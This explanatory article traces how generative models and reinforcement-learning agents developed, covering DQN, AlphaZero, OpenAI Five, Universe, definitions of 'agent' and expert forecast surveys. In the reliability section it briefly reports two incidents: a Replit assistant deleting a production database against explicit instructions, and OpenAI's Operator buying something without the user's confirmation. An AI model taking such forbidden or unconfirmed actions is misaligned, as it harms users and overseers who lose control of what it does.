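# Which AI capabilities arrive first: generative models or sequential decision-making agents

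## What generative models and decision-making agents are

Generative models are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that produce text, images, sound and video, such as a program that drafts a letter. Sequential decision-making agents are AI systems that choose actions over many steps, and each action changes the situation in which they choose the next one. Examples include a program that plays Go and one that logs into an airline's website and changes a ticket. Researchers long disagreed about which kind of system would mature first. The answer depends on how engineers train each kind and on what "first" means.

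### Generative models

A generative model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns the probability distribution of a body of data well enough to produce new examples that resemble that data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the mathematics, starts with the unknown distribution that real sentences or photographs come from, which can be sampled even though nobody can write it down. The network defines a second distribution, and training adjusts the parameters to bring it closer to the first.

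The usual measure of that gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over real data of log p(data) − log p(model). The first term does not depend on the network, so training can shrink the gap only by raising the probability that the model gives to things that occur in the data. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. The divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something in the data, so the objective pushes the model to cover the whole collection rather than model only part of it well.

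Text has a convenient structure for this. A language model treats a passage as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each one from those before it. The log-probability of the whole passage is then a sum:

log p(passage) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after the first five words. The term for "Paris" in the sum is then −1.61. If an update to the parameters raises the probability to 0.9, the term becomes −0.11. The document already contains the answer, so nobody has to grade the model's prediction. Each token provides a correction like this, so a page of a thousand tokens provides about a thousand. To write new text, the model draws a token from its predicted distribution, adds it to the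 passage and repeats.

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to real pictures in small steps, and the network learns to undo the steps. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image remains.

Language models are trained directly to raise the likelihood, which is the probability they assign to the training data. Diffusion models are trained using a bound on the likelihood instead. Generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model, don't use likelihood. They train one network to make samples and another to tell those samples from real ones. All three kinds of model learn to produce outputs that resemble a collection of examples that exists before training begins.

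### Sequential decision problems

The standard description of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. In it, a state describes the situation, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. Transition probabilities, written P(next state | state, action), give the chance of each possible next state. A reward is a number that scores a step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

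What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99. An agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps earns a discounted return of 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, while one that takes 17 steps earns 0.84, so the quicker policy scores higher. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected return. The agent often sees only part of the state. In a maze, for example, a door may look the same from several locations that call for different moves, so the agent needs some memory of where it has been.

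Reinforcement learning is the main way to train a policy when nobody can write down the right one. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes it as learning behaviour through trial-and-error interaction with a dynamic environment. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, the agent runs its current policy many times. The algorithm then makes the actions from high-scoring runs more probable and those from low-scoring runs less probable.

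A reward is a much poorer training signal than text. Text provides a language model with the correct next token, whereas a reward scores what the agent did without indicating what it should have done instead. The agent must also generate its own training data by acting, and a bad policy mostly leads it to situations from which it can learn little.

Sparse rewards, which come rarely and often only when a whole task has succeeded, make this worse. If a task has ten successive choices between two options and only one sequence earns the reward, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. Every failure scores zero, even one that went wrong only at the last choice. With twenty choices, the success rate falls to about one in a million.

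Even a success is hard to learn from, because the agent has to work out which of its actions produced it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace this credit assignment problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who described it in 1961. They illustrate it with a toy environment in which the agent chooses between two actions in every state, but only the first choice determines whether it reaches the reward. After a successful run, a method like REINFORCE in its basic form makes every action the agent took more probable, because it uses only the final score. Over many runs, the updates to the irrelevant actions cancel out and the effect of the first action gradually becomes clear. This takes more runs in longer tasks, because any one action explains a smaller share of the outcome.

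### One trip, two problems

Planning a holiday shows the difference between generative models and decision-making agents. Suppose someone wants four days in Lisbon, with flights, a hotel and a museum visit, within a budget. Writing the itinerary is a generation problem. The model produces a page of text without booking anything, and if the page contains a mistake, the traveller can ask for another version.

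Booking the same trip is a sequential decision problem. The state includes the seats still on sale, current prices, the tickets already held and the money spent. An airline task in *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) gives a realistic set of four actions: retrieve the booking, search for alternatives, get a quote for a change, and commit the change once the customer has confirmed it. The first three actions collect information, and the fourth changes the booking.

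Suppose the agent has paid for a non-refundable hotel when the last seats on the outbound flight sell out. A written itinerary could be fixed by editing a few lines, but an agent booking the trip has to continue with part of the budget spent and the next flight landing after the museum closes. The mistake, if there was one, was probably buying the hotel before the flight, several steps before anything went wrong. Working out which earlier action led to a bad outcome is an example of the credit assignment problem.

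Research on "travel agents" does not always test this second problem. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of revising an accepted itinerary after a cancellation or closure, using 500 cases with one disruption each. In the most successful set-up, a language model extracted the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver built a new plan. This handled 97.0% of cases correctly, counting correct refusals where no valid plan existed, but its successful repairs kept only about 65% of the original arrangements. Language models that edited the itinerary directly kept about 92%, but handled only 67.0% to 88.6% of cases correctly, depending on the model. The task is still closer to rewriting an itinerary than to booking a trip, because the system is given the disruption at the start, buys nothing, and makes no choices that affect what happens next.

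*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on simulated travel tasks in which every use of a tool has a price. The agent must find the cheapest sequence of tools, and tools can fail or change price partway through. GPT-5, the best of the ten models tested, matched the cheapest sequence exactly in fewer than 75% of the hardest tasks when conditions stayed fixed, and in about 35% when prices changed midway. Newer models have since replaced all ten, and the scoring is strict, because an agent that reaches the right answer with a slightly more expensive sequence scores nothing. The drop between the two conditions is more informative than either figure. In one respect the test is easier than real travel planning, because the goal stays reachable after every disruption.

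### One network can learn both

Generative models and decision-making agents differ in the problem they are trained to solve, and engineers can train the same network on both. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning for large language models (LLMs), describes two stages. Pre-training fits the network to a fixed body of text by maximum likelihood. Engineers can then treat the same network as a policy and train it on rewards.

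Such training need not involve a sequence of decisions. In the simpler version, the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets one score, which makes it reinforcement learning with a horizon of a single step. A chatbot tuned this way on human ratings gets no practice in responding to the consequences of its earlier actions. In the longer version, which Zhang and colleagues call agentic reinforcement learning, the model acts, observes the result and acts again, and the training maximises the discounted return over the whole run.

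A language model acting as an agent outputs both ordinary text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and actions, which fetch information or change something. One network can produce both because an action, such as a search query or a booking command, is also a string of text. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a loop in which the model reads a goal and an observation, writes some reasoning, and then writes an action. The environment executes the action and returns the next observation. The model receives a reward only at the end, if the task succeeded.

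A language model writing a paragraph also makes a sequence of choices, since each token affects the later ones. Formally, one can describe text generation as a Markov decision process in which every token is an action. The transitions are trivial, however, because each choice adds one token to the text with certainty and nothing else changes. Sequential decision-making is difficult largely because the environment responds, sometimes unpredictably, and the agent cannot fully see it.

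### What people mean by "agent"

Researchers, developers and companies use the word "agent" for very different things. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. One of the most recent covers only systems powered by language models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer to grade systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, which lets them compare the Go program AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car and a chatbot without first deciding which of them are agents.

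Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that a thermostat is an agent in the broadest sense of the word. They focus on a more demanding kind of agency, in which a system pursues its goals through something like beliefs, desires and intentions.

Software developers have mostly settled on a more practical definition of "agent". The programmer Simon Willison once gathered 211 definitions from people on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he adopted the definition that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenAI has used the term less consistently. It sold a browser-automation feature as "ChatGPT agent" and, as Willison recorded, told journalists that an agent is a system that can do work independently on a user's behalf. Business people often use the term to mean a substitute for an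 employee.

Because of these differences, claims about when agents will arrive can seem to conflict when they don't. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that agents would take about a decade to work properly. Willison had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" just the day before, but in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) he saw that the two claims were compatible. Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern you could hire, who would remember what you told them. Willison meant programs that write code by running tools in a loop, which were already in use.

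The most useful definition of an agent for comparing the two families is an intermediate one: a system that pursues a goal by choosing actions, observing the results and choosing again. This definition covers both Go programs and coding assistants, and it doesn't require an agent to replace an employee.

### Three senses of "arrive"

"Arrive" can mean a first demonstration in a narrow setting, a reliable general ability, or use by large numbers of people. Agents were demonstrated in narrow settings first, but generative models were first to gain broad abilities and wide use.

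Reinforcement learning had produced programs that beat strong human players at Atari games and Go years before a language model could write a dependable page on a topic of the user's choosing, but those programs handled only a narrow range of tasks. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) summarises the 2023 framework *Levels of AGI* as separating performance, the depth of a system's ability at a given task, from generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches a set standard. AlphaGo had very high performance but almost no generality, while early general-purpose chatbots did passable work on a wide variety of requests.

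A general ability is not necessarily a reliable one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models on two benchmarks and scored reliability separately from accuracy. For one reliability measure, they ran each task several times and computed (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its results are predictable. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability rose only a little. The paper also cites failures in real use: an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

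Generative models are also unreliable. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, unreliability, including invented facts, was the most common concern about AI. But a reader can check a paragraph before acting on it, whereas an agent may spend money before anyone checks its decision. An agent can therefore need to be more reliable than a writing assistant to be acceptable, and a fair comparison of arrival dates has to account for that.

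Wide use is the easiest sense to observe but a poor guide to the other two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that *Levels of AGI* leaves deployment out of its criteria because legal, ethical and safety concerns can keep a capable system off the market. In the Replit case, by contrast, a company released an agent to customers before it was reliable.

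## 2013–2019: agents that learned to play games

Between 2013 and 2019, many of the most celebrated results in AI came from agents that learned games by trial and error, and many researchers came to see such agents as the route to general AI. In the early 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon had already learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached the level of the best human players, but attempts to repeat this in chess and Go went badly. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) recounts that these failures led many to believe backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice push the program into a wide range of positions. The paper, from the London company DeepMind, revived the approach with a deep neural network.

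### The deep Q-network

The deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. It received only the screen image, the changes in the score and the list of possible joystick moves, without any description of objects such as balls or enemies.

The network estimates a quantity called Q. Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew Q exactly could simply pick the action with the highest value. The Bellman equation ties each value to the next one, where s′ is the situation that follows and the maximum runs over the actions available there:

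Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Q-learning turns this equation into a training rule. For example, the network might estimate the value of moving the paddle left at 2.0. The agent moves left and scores 1 point, and the network estimates the value of the best action in the new situation at 3.0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so the update raises the estimate from 2.0 towards 3.97. The target is still partly a guess, but it includes a reward the agent actually received. Over many updates, that reward also changes the estimates for the earlier actions that led to it.

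Training repeats a short loop:

1. The program shrinks the last four frames to small grey images and stacks them, so that the network can detect motion.
2. The network outputs a Q value for each available action, of which there are between 4 and 18.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest value, or sometimes a random one. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
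4. The program stores what happened in a memory of the most recent million frames.
5. The algorithm draws 32 stored steps at random and moves the network's estimates towards their targets.

The memory, called experience replay, makes learning more stable when an agent generates its own data. Successive frames of a game are almost identical. If the agent currently tends to move left, nearly all its new data also comes from the left of the screen, and training can get stuck there. Random draws from the memory mix old behaviour with new. Performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind switched replay off (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015, *From Pixels to Actions*).

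Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on 10 million frames, which is at least 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second. It beat an expert human on three of the seven games, averaging 168 points to the human's 31 on Breakout. On Seaquest it averaged 1,705 points to the human's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed the weak results to the need for long-term strategy in those games.

By 2015 DeepMind had tested DQN on 49 games, and it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level on over half of them. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks. Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN the first general-purpose learning agent of its kind and imagined a Google app that could plan a backpacking trip through Europe.

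The method failed almost completely on some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a rolling skull before scoring any points, and random moves hardly ever get that far. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) got much better results by starting the agent from positions that human players had already reached, so the agent relied on people to find the reward first.

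### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves, and nobody had written good rules for judging who is ahead. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo had learned first from databases of human games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

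*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a network with two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each move, and the value output predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each training move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. These favour moves that the policy rates as probable, that have led to positions with high values, and that the search has rarely tried. The program then uses how often the search tried each move to calculate new probabilities, which are usually better than the policy's original ones because they take later moves into account.

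The program plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result z. Training then reduces

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term makes the value output a better predictor of results. The second makes the policy output resemble the conclusions of the search. A better network guides the next search better, which gives the network better targets to copy.

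The second term has the same form as a language model's training objective, but AlphaZero had to produce its own targets by searching. These targets gave it a detailed correction at every move instead of a single score at the end. Self-play also solved the problem of sparse rewards, because a game like Go between two equally strong players almost always has a winner, even when both play badly.

AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. To train, it played 44 million games of chess and 21 million games of Go. A person who played ten games of Go a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000. AlphaZero played its 21 million in 34 hours, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and simulated games don't have to wait for human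 players.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

In board games, both players see everything, and a game lasts a few hundred moves at most. Researchers next turned to video games that resembled the real world more closely. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, each time choosing among at least 8,000 possible actions. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to nil.

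In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) attribute the result mainly to scale. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a descendant of REINFORCE that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set margin in one round of updates. This keeps a lucky or unlucky batch of games from badly damaging the policy. The agent played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It trained on about two million frames every two seconds for 180 days, which amounts to tens of thousands of years of play.

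The engineers also gave the agent a lot of help. A reward only for winning would have come once in 20,000 decisions, so they added smaller rewards for things like collecting resources, which they found important for successful training. Hand-written scripts bought the items. The agent received the state of the game as data rather than images, because drawing every frame would have required many times more computing. It could play with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

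After the championship match, OpenAI let the public play against the agent, which won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure somewhat overstates the agent's strength, because OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that human players abandoned as wins. Still, only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it.

DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build an economy and an army at the same time. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved by playing in a league of agents, some of which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. By January 2019, each agent in the league had gone through up to 200 years of play. Later that year, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

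### What these agents could not do

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that a program could be both general and strong. Its generality was limited: the same algorithm worked for three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the network that had mastered Go could not play chess. OpenAI Five had trouble even with changes to its own game. Dota 2's publisher regularly altered the rules, and OpenAI had to develop a technique it called surgery to carry the old parameters into a modified network. Without it, OpenAI would have had to repeat months of training after each change.

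In 2018 OpenAI used levels from the video game Sonic the Hedgehog to test directly whether agents could transfer what they had learned to new levels. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) reports that algorithms got about 18 hours of play on each previously unseen test level. Training a network with PPO on other levels first nearly doubled its score, but agents still scored far below humans, who had two hours of practice on other levels and one hour on each test level. A month later, OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) noted that earlier research had mostly optimised agents for single tasks.

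The other limitation was that these agents needed a fast simulator and a clear score. AlphaZero used the exact rules of each game to work out the consequences of any move. Dota 2 kept a running count of gold, kills and buildings, and engineers could run thousands of copies at once. Office work lacks both, since nobody can replay a tax return millions of times and many tasks have no running score to show whether they are going well.

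### Universe

In December 2016, OpenAI released *Universe*, a platform with which it tried to get beyond single games. *Universe* let an agent use almost any program as a person does, by looking at the pixels on a screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It came with a thousand environments, including Flash games, driving in Grand Theft Auto V and tasks in a web browser. OpenAI called AlphaGo narrow AI because it couldn't be told the rules of a different board game and then play it. OpenAI hoped that a single agent with experience of many environments would learn new ones quickly, which it described as a major step towards general intelligence.

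In 2016, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, suggested in *Issue 19* of the newsletter *Import AI* that AI's "new strategic battleground" would be environments and computation rather than fixed datasets.

Rewards were a problem for Universe from the start. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games came with a reward function, and OpenAI had to build a separate neural network to read scores off the screen. Web tasks were harder still. For *World of Bits*, the browser part of the project, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) paid crowdworkers to write tasks and demonstrate them on real websites. They saved copies of the sites because live pages change and an agent in training might make real flight bookings.

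Rewards were such an obstacle because an agent acting at random may almost never earn one. Suppose a web page offers 20 possible clicks, and a task gives a reward only after 10 correct clicks in a row. An agent that clicks at random would succeed about once in 10 trillion attempts (a probability of (1/20)¹⁰). A thousand copies, each making one click per second, would take more than 3,000 years on average to succeed once. If the page instead gave a point for each correct click and let the agent try again from there, random clicking would take about 200 clicks.

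Prior knowledge has a similarly large effect. The chance of success depends on the tenth power of the chance of getting each click right:

| Chance that each click is right | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (random) | about 10 trillion |
| 1 in 5 | about 10 million |
| 1 in 2 | 1,024 |
| 9 in 10 | about 3 |

Real tasks are often easier because their steps can vary. A form, for example, may accept its fields in any order. But an agent that can read still has a large advantage. It can guess that the "Forward" button forwards an email, while an agent with no prior knowledge sees only coloured pixels.

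Experiments on small web pages followed the same pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to copy human demonstrations, then continued its training with reinforcement learning. The agent succeeded 98% of the time on a task that required ticking up to six boxes, but never succeeded when the task had up to twelve boxes and took 13 steps. It tended to press "Submit" too early, probably because every demonstration included that button while the boxes varied. It also sometimes ticked and unticked the same box repeatedly.

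Liu and colleagues improved on this by extracting an outline from each demonstration, such as "click an email title, click a Forward button, type an address, click Send". The agent explored only actions that fitted an outline, which reduced the 20 options at each step. Success on the 13-step task rose to 84%. On another task, which took up to 12 steps and required acting on every matching social media post, the success rate was still zero.

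OpenAI abandoned Universe in 2018. In *Retro Contest*, it said it hadn't been able to get good results because the environments didn't wait for the agent to decide, they could run only in real time, and reading the game's state off the screen was unreliable. OpenAI deprecated the Universe code and pointed users to Retro, a collection of classic console games.

### Was it a misstep?

Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on the browser tasks, later gave a deeper reason for the failure. In Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he called the whole effort to train agents on games a "misstep" that the early OpenAI shared. He had doubted at the time that games would lead to something like an accountant. But he thought his own web agents had also come far too early, because an agent that presses keys and clicks at random hardly ever finds a reward. They lacked representations, the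 internal features a network uses to interpret its input. Karpathy argued that "you have to get the representations first", which today's computer-using agents do through a language model's pre-training.

The web experiments mostly support him. Liu and colleagues used small, self-contained pages that had none of the technical faults OpenAI blamed for Universe's failure, and reinforcement learning still failed on many of the longer tasks. Better engineering would have made Universe faster, but even a thousandfold speed-up does little when the odds of success are one in 10 trillion. His argument is weaker as a criticism of the game research. AlphaZero started from random parameters and needed no pre-training, because self-play and search gave it plenty to learn from. Representations have to come first for tasks with rare rewards and slow attempts, which include most office work but not Go.

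The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agreed that researchers had pursued agents too soon, but pointed out that concentrated work on Atari and Universe had brought real progress before it stalled. Much of that work was also reusable, so the effort arguably paid off later. OpenAI used PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, to tune language models on human ratings in 2022. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, combined a language model with AlphaZero's algorithm. Universe's method of training agents first on human demonstrations and then on rewards resembles how developers later trained language models to act.

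Even so, the original plan of producing general intelligence through experience of enough games and websites alone did not work. The methods became useful for general agents once a language model could supply a starting policy that already got many of the clicks right. Karpathy's word "misstep" therefore fairly describes the order in which researchers tried things, but it is too harsh on the algorithms they developed.

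## 2016: what researchers expected to come first

In the early summer of 2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, several hundred AI researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each task on a list. Overall, they expected AI to master games sooner than writing, music or video. By February 2023, AI had done more of the generative tasks on the list than of the game and robot tasks.

### The survey

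*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) responded. The questions covered 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and each person received a random selection. A task counted as feasible if a leading, well-funded lab could, within a year, build an AI to do it, whether or not any lab would choose to.

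Some researchers estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two groups' answers were often inconsistent. For producing a song good enough for the US top forty, the first group's median estimate was a 50% chance after 10 years, while the second group's was a 27.5% chance within 10 years.

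Grace and colleagues combined the two forms by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. This gave 2026 for the school essay and 2049 for a bestselling book. The table below uses the simpler medians from *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account by AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey.

| Generative and language tasks | Years to an even chance | Chance within 10 years | Game and robot tasks | Years to an even chance | Chance within 10 years |
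|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers found online | 5 | 50% | World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% |
| Translation, as well as a fluent amateur | 7 | 50% | New levels of Angry Birds | 4 | 90% |
| High-school history essay | 7 | 25% | StarCraft II, against the best players | 5 | 70% |
| Reading aloud like a voice actor | 10 | 50% | Half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 5 | 40% |
| Simple Python code | 10 | 50% | Folding laundry | 5.5 | 55% |
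| Open-ended factual answers | 10 | 50% | Go, with no more practice than a human | 8.5 | 10% |
| Top-forty song | 10 | 27.5% | Any random computer game, as a novice | 10 | 25% |
| Convincing new "Taylor Swift" song | 10 | 60% | All Atari games | 10 | 50% |
| Video of a scene from a new angle | 10 | 50% | 5 km race against the fastest runners | 10 | 30% |
| Bestselling novel or story | 30 | 1% | Any LEGO set | 10 | 57.5% |
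| **Median** | **10** | **50%** | **Median** | **7** | **52.5%** |

The grouping was made for this reference. It leaves out 12 tasks that don't clearly belong in either group, such as proving theorems and classifying images. Including a few of them makes little difference. Adding transcribing speech and explaining a game move to the first group would leave its median at 10 years, and adding telephone banking to the second would lower its median to 6.

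The form of the question matters more. In the first form, researchers expected the game and robot tasks three years sooner. In the second, they gave the two groups almost the same chance at 10 years, but at 20 years the median chance was 80% for the game and robot tasks and 67.5% for the other group.

The gap also comes entirely from the seven games, which have a median of 5 years. The three robot tasks have a median of 10, the same as the generative tasks. Nothing in the second group resembles booking a trip or doing office work on a computer. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers expected game-playing to come first, but it provides little evidence about agents as the term is now used.

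Few people answered each question, and they disagreed widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) lists the 2016 answers alongside those from a later survey. For StarCraft, 12 people gave a date in the first form, and their estimates of the time until an even chance of success ranged from 2 to 60 years. For laundry, 14 people gave estimates ranging from 1 to 100 years.

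### What had arrived by February 2023

Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts from the first form of the question using the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Because a task counted as "feasible" if a lab could do the work within a year, Levermore compared the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with what AI had publicly achieved after about 6.5 years.

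The researchers scored 0.21. They had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that AI had done 10. Their general sense of the pace was good, because the score would have been worse if every forecast had been 1.5 times longer or shorter. But text generation and coding had advanced faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

Researchers had given six of the 20 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by that point. Five were games or robot tasks (poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft, Atari in 20 minutes and laundry), and the sixth was factual answers. Of these, only poker and factual answers had arrived, in Levermore's judgement. Three other generative tasks had arrived early (Python code, open-ended answers and the video of a scene), bringing the total to four generative tasks and one game.

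Levermore also tested whether the researchers had the order of tasks right by randomly shuffling their forecast dates among the 32 tasks. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, much worse than the real ones, so the researchers knew something about which tasks were harder. For example, they expected publishable mathematical theorems to take 50 years, and these had not arrived by 2023. But the test covers the whole list, so a forecaster can do well on it and still get the order of two groups wrong.

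Scoring the two groups separately with Levermore's method gives 0.11 for the game and robot tasks and 0.27 for the generative ones. The generative score is worse than always forecasting 50% would have earned. Most of the error comes from the three early arrivals, which the method counts as 10% forecasts. This is somewhat unfair to the researchers, because the method rounds down. They gave Python code a 10% chance after 3 years and a 50% chance after 10, so their real estimate for 5.5 years was presumably between the two.

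Several of the verdicts are open to dispute. Levermore at first counted the StarCraft task as done, then reversed this after readers objected. AlphaStar had outranked almost all active players, but the task was to beat the very best at least half the time, using only video of the screen. Another reader replied that AlphaStar had played under limits on how fast it could act, and that a lab could probably have closed the gap within a year. The verdict does not affect the Brier score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

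The school essay matters more. Levermore counted it as not done, partly because a teacher had given two history essays by ChatGPT 9 out of 20 or less. Readers found this surprising because school essays were an obvious use for ChatGPT. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Levermore accepted in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that GPT-4's abilities seemed fully developed by February, but left it out because including it would have broken the scoring criteria. Counting the essay as done would raise the score to 0.24.

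Zhang and colleagues also disagree with Levermore about Atari. They counted "all Atari games" as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the standard set of 57 games. Levermore did not count this result, which covers only a fraction of the console's several hundred games. If both Atari and the essay counted, the researchers' score would be 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Their good overall grade therefore depends on a few close judgements. Generative models would still lead agents by four tasks to three even if every disputed verdict on StarCraft and Atari were decided in the agents' favour.

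By December 2026, every task in the table except the bestseller had passed the date by which researchers gave it an even chance of being achieved. Language models now routinely write good school essays and translate as well as a fluent amateur, which settles two of the 2023 disputes.

| Status | Generative and language tasks | Game and robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Done by February 2023 | Factual answers, Python code, open-ended answers, video of a scene | Poker |
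| Disputed in 2023, done by December 2026 | Translation, school essay | |
| Depends on how one reads the task | | StarCraft, all Atari games |
| Not done at Levermore's scoring in February 2023 | Reading aloud, top-forty song, "Taylor Swift" song, bestseller | Angry Birds, Atari in 20 minutes, laundry, Go with little practice, any random game, 5 km race, LEGO |

The last row describes early 2023. AI may have done some of those tasks since, but that would not change which group was ahead then.

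### How the forecasts moved

Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise in late 2019, after OpenAI Five and AlphaStar but before ChatGPT. They used 296 researchers' answers and repeated 18 of the 2016 tasks. They also made the question stricter: an AI now had to have achieved the task publicly, so that it would be easier to tell whether a forecast had come true. Even so, the expected date moved closer for 13 of the 18 tasks. These are the dates for an even chance, for the ten repeated tasks that appear in the two groups:

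| Task | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | 2025 | 2024 |
| Translation | 2024 | 2025 |
| History essay (college level in 2019) | 2025 | 2026 |
| Python code | 2031 | 2028 |
| Top-forty song | 2038 | 2031 |
| Bestseller | 2058 | 2034 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2022 |
| All Atari games | 2033 | 2024 |
| Laundry | 2024 | 2026 |
| LEGO | 2035 | 2028 |

The 2016 dates differ from the medians given earlier because Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and combined both forms of the question.

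The forecast for the bestseller changed by far the most, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may have been the reason. But researchers became more optimistic about Atari and LEGO too, and in 2019 they still expected Angry Birds and Atari first. The changes are uncertain, since each task had only about 36 forecasts and few of the individual shifts were statistically significant. Respondents also weren't always well informed about their own field. They expected the Atari result in 2024, but DeepMind announced it about half a year after the survey.

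The order is reversed in the survey of October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from 2,778 researchers, with around 250 estimates per task. Their chart appears to list the tasks from soonest to latest. Python code and the school essay come first. Of the 20 tasks in the two groups, seven of the first ten are generative, while seven of the last ten are games or robot tasks. LEGO, the 5 km race and Go with little practice come last.

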